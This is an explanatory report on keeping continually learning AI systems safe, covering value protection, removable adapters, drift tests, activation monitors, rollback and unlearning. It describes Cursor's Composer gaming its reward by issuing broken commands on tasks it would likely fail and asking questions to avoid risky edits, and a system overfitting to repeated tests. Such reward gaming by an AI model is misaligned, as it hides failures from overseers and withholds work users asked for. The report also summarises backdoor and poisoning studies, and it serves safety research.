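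### Protecting values more than facts

People don't give up their basic principles as easily as their beliefs about the weather. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, suggests building the same difference into AI systems, so that new data can easily change beliefs about the world but not fundamental values. One candidate is elastic weight consolidation, a method against forgetting that Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss on new data:

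$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the old value of weight $i$, and $F_i$ measures how much the old behaviour depends on that weight. If the developer calculates $F_i from examples of honesty and refusal, the weights behind those behaviours become harder to change, while the rest can still change freely.

This works well only if different weights handle values and skills. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that in today's models the same weights handle both, and suggests designing future systems with a stable part and a part that learns. Stiff values are also slow to correct if the developer got them wrong, and they don't prevent the change Herd described, in which new beliefs alter how a model applies a value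 that stays the same.

### Learning somewhere removable

A developer can keep new lessons out of the main weights. The system could first store them as notes or in an adapter, a small set of added weights that the developer can switch off. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends memories that people can read, edit, delete and detach from the main model.

This also makes testing easier. The developer can measure what last month's lessons did by running the assistant with and without that month's adapter, which requires no extra training. If the adapter makes the assistant worse at mentioning defects, the developer can drop it.

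However, lessons in separate adapters don't build on each other. Chan points out that most current uses of adapters and retrieval are single steps, whereas human learning accumulates. For a model's lessons to accumulate, the developer eventually has to move them into the main weights, and should do so only after a trial period.

### Detecting a changed disposition

Any test has a smallest change it can detect. Kaplan (2026), of Stanford University, measured this limit for two small open models in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. One test consisted of 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would take more resources or access than its task required. Every model answered everything twice, and the two sets of answers differed by about as much as chance would predict.

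For Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, the test would detect a shift of about 3 percentage points four times out of five. Detecting a shift half that size as reliably would take four times as many questions. For Llama, whose answers varied more, the smallest detectable shift was 8 to 11 points. So when a developer reports "no change", it matters a great deal how large a change the test could have missed.

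Kaplan then fine-tuned copies of Qwen on 6,000 pieces of medical advice. One copy was trained on only correct advice, and another on a mix that was three-quarters subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the second copy's share of good answers was 1.2 percentage points lower than the first's, which is within the noise, but with reasoning off it was 30.4 points lower. Reasoning seems to override the model's altered tendencies, so a company that turned it off to save money could expose drift that the usual tests had missed. Developers should test with reasoning both on and off.

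A test can also fail because it measures the wrong things. Pallakonda and colleagues found that neither standard benchmarks nor alignment benchmarks separated their backdoored agents from clean ones.

Reading a model's internal activity takes fewer resources than judging its answers. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven directions in that activity, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, while fine-tuning four open models. On new datasets, their monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm by the time the misbehaviour became measurable.

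These results come from adapters trained on 1,000 examples, and the monitor may need recalibrating for other setups. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights, the size of the internal shift levelled off by the first check, after ten updates. The shift might level off as early in a sample-efficient learner, leaving no gradual rise for a monitor to detect.

### Fixed and fresh tests

A developer can use a fixed set of questions to compare the system with its released version. Checks that only compare one day with the next can miss slow drift. If a test detects shifts of at least 3 points and the system drifts by half a point a day, the daily change is too small to detect, but the gap from the released version reaches 3 points in six days.

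A system that keeps learning may learn from its tests. Chan warns that it could overfit to questions it sees repeatedly. To prevent this, the developer can test a copy with learning switched off and delete the copy afterwards. Each round of testing should also include new questions. If scores hold up on the repeated questions but fall on the new ones, the system has probably overfit to the repeated ones.

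Right answers can also change, so last year's best printer may be a poor choice today. Chan suggests checking for behavior that should stay the same even when the facts change. For example, the assistant's recommendation shouldn't change when the developer swaps two sellers' names without changing prices or quality.

### When to test

Checks should come after a set amount of learning instead of a set time, because a system that handles a million conversations a day can learn more in an hour than a rarely used one learns in a year. Suppose a harmful change takes 1,000 interactions. A check every 500 interactions can catch it halfway. If a more sample-efficient system changes after 5, the same schedule could leave it misbehaving for almost 500 interactions before the next check.

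Checking more often soon becomes impractical. Kaplan's test of resource-seeking requires 360 answers each time. Running it every 500 conversations adds 0.7 test answers per conversation, while running it every 5 adds 72. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests retesting whenever a system moves a set distance from the version that evaluators approved. That would save tests when little has changed, but a fast learner could still exceed that distance and do harm before the test finishes.

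A developer can collect 500 conversations, train a copy of the model on them, and release the copy only if it passes a set of tests. Even a change the model can learn from five examples is then tested before it reaches users. The drawback is that customers don't benefit from what the model learns until the next release.

The company Cursor already works this way with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, retrains the model, tests it and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies to the improved model.

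The team also found the model exploiting the reward. Because training ignored examples with broken commands, Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor caught the second habit by monitoring how often the model edited code. Tests of general coding ability might easily have missed it, so developers should also track ordinary behaviour for sudden changes.

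### Forecasting where a system is heading

Testing after every update shows what a system is like now. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) proposes also studying how it could change. Before release, evaluators would put many copies through long simulated histories with friendly, demanding and hostile users. At intervals they would pause learning and measure each copy's abilities and tendencies. They could then use the records to train a monitor that uses a system's current state and upcoming inputs to predict how it will behave later.

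A forecast could stop a shopping assistant from learning from a batch of conversations that would make it dishonest. It could also reveal an attack in which each message looks innocent but the sequence as a whole has a harmful effect.

Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two serious obstacles to their proposal. First, small differences may grow exponentially, as they do in weather. If a difference doubled every 50 interactions, it would be a million times larger after 1,000, making a forecast that far ahead impossible. Second, a system may settle into several different patterns of behaviour, some of which the simulations never reach. If 300 simulated histories all end well, the true rate of bad endings could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 bad assistants among a million. That calculation assumes ordinary users, whereas an attacker would deliberately look for the bad endings.

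Greater sample efficiency probably makes forecasting harder, because a single document can make two otherwise identical copies diverge. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems to be predictable, for instance by limiting their learning to what can be forecast, and by pausing or reversing it when forecasts become unreliable. These are still proposals, but developers could start testing them now on assistants with memory.

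### Undoing a bad lesson

The simplest remedy is to return to a saved copy. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends keeping the old version whenever a developer retrains a whole model, because retraining can change every behaviour at once. A developer who keeps a series of copies can also find when the problem began by testing the middle copy, ruling out the half that can't contain the change, and repeating. Ten tests are enough for 1,000 copies if the problem persisted once it appeared and the test reliably detects it.

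Restoring an earlier version also erases everything good that the system has learned since. The developer can then retrain it on the stored conversations, leaving out the suspicious ones, and a sample-efficient learner will recover quickly. However, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that keeping many copies of an agent may become too expensive if each has a large memory. The developer must restore the memory along with the weights, or the restored model may relearn the same bad lesson from old notes.

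A text memory is easy to delete, but other entries may still contain its claim. Each entry should therefore list the entries it was based on, so that the developer can delete a false claim along with everything derived from it.

Removing a lesson from the weights is much harder. Retraining without the suspect data is the most dependable method, but it requires finding that data, and repeating a large model's pretraining could take months. A learner that needed a thousandth as much data could make retraining routine.

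Unlearning methods make a small adjustment to a finished model to remove something it has learned. In 2024, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several of these methods on poisoned image classifiers and language models, and found that none reliably removed the poison's effects, even with a lot of computing power. Another 2024 study, by Deeb and Roger, applied unlearning to a set of facts and then fine-tuned the models on some of them. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it. A more sample-efficient model might recover hidden information from even fewer examples.

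### Continuing character training

If later learning weakens a model's values, the developer can keep teaching them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes a daily cycle like Cursor's, with a small amount of character training before each updated model goes back to users. Nobody has yet reported trying this on a system that learns from its users, and Cursor's account doesn't mention character training.

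The nearest evidence comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), in which researchers trained models towards chosen values from the start of pretraining. They then trained the finished models on 60,000 examples from a chemistry education dataset. The models' values weakened, and the success rate of direct requests for harmful content rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Early value training gave no clear protection against this. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2% and reversed most of the other losses.

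Including one safety example for every 20 new ones adds only 5% to the training data. If a more sample-efficient learner responded ten times as strongly to both kinds of example, the same ratio might still work. But the developer would have to spread the safety examples through the new data instead of adding them at the end of the day, because the model could change after just five new examples.

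The experiment used harmless data and tested behaviour close to what the safety examples taught. Backdoors can survive clean training that never addresses them. Regular character training therefore looks like a good defence against gradual drift but a weak one against a hidden trigger.

### Choosing a defence for each channel

The best defence depends on how an example enters the system and how easily the developer can remove its effects. Prevention matters most in pretraining, because retraining is expensive. In fine-tuning, the developer can run a trial before committing. A single memory entry can do harm, so the system has to control what it saves. When a system learns while in use, its customers choose the examples, so the developer should expect it to learn some bad lessons and make them easy to reverse.

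| Channel | Defence that matters most | If the dose falls tenfold | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Known sources, with a limit on how much each can contribute | Cut the limit tenfold, or use a smaller dataset that people can inspect | Harmless test documents that the developer planted get through and change the model's answers |
| Fine-tuning | A trial on a copy, compared with a second copy trained on trusted data | Use smaller batches between tests; retraining becomes cheaper | The two copies differ on subjects that the training data never mentioned |
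| Memory | Trusted origin or independent confirmation before saving | Little changes where one entry is already enough; the model may act on it more often | Switching memory off changes an important decision, and nobody can trace the entry responsible |
| Learning in use | Removable lessons that wait for a test before release, with saved copies to return to | Test after a tenth as much learning, or keep lessons waiting until they pass | A shift from the released version appears in new conversations, or remains after the developer restores an old copy |
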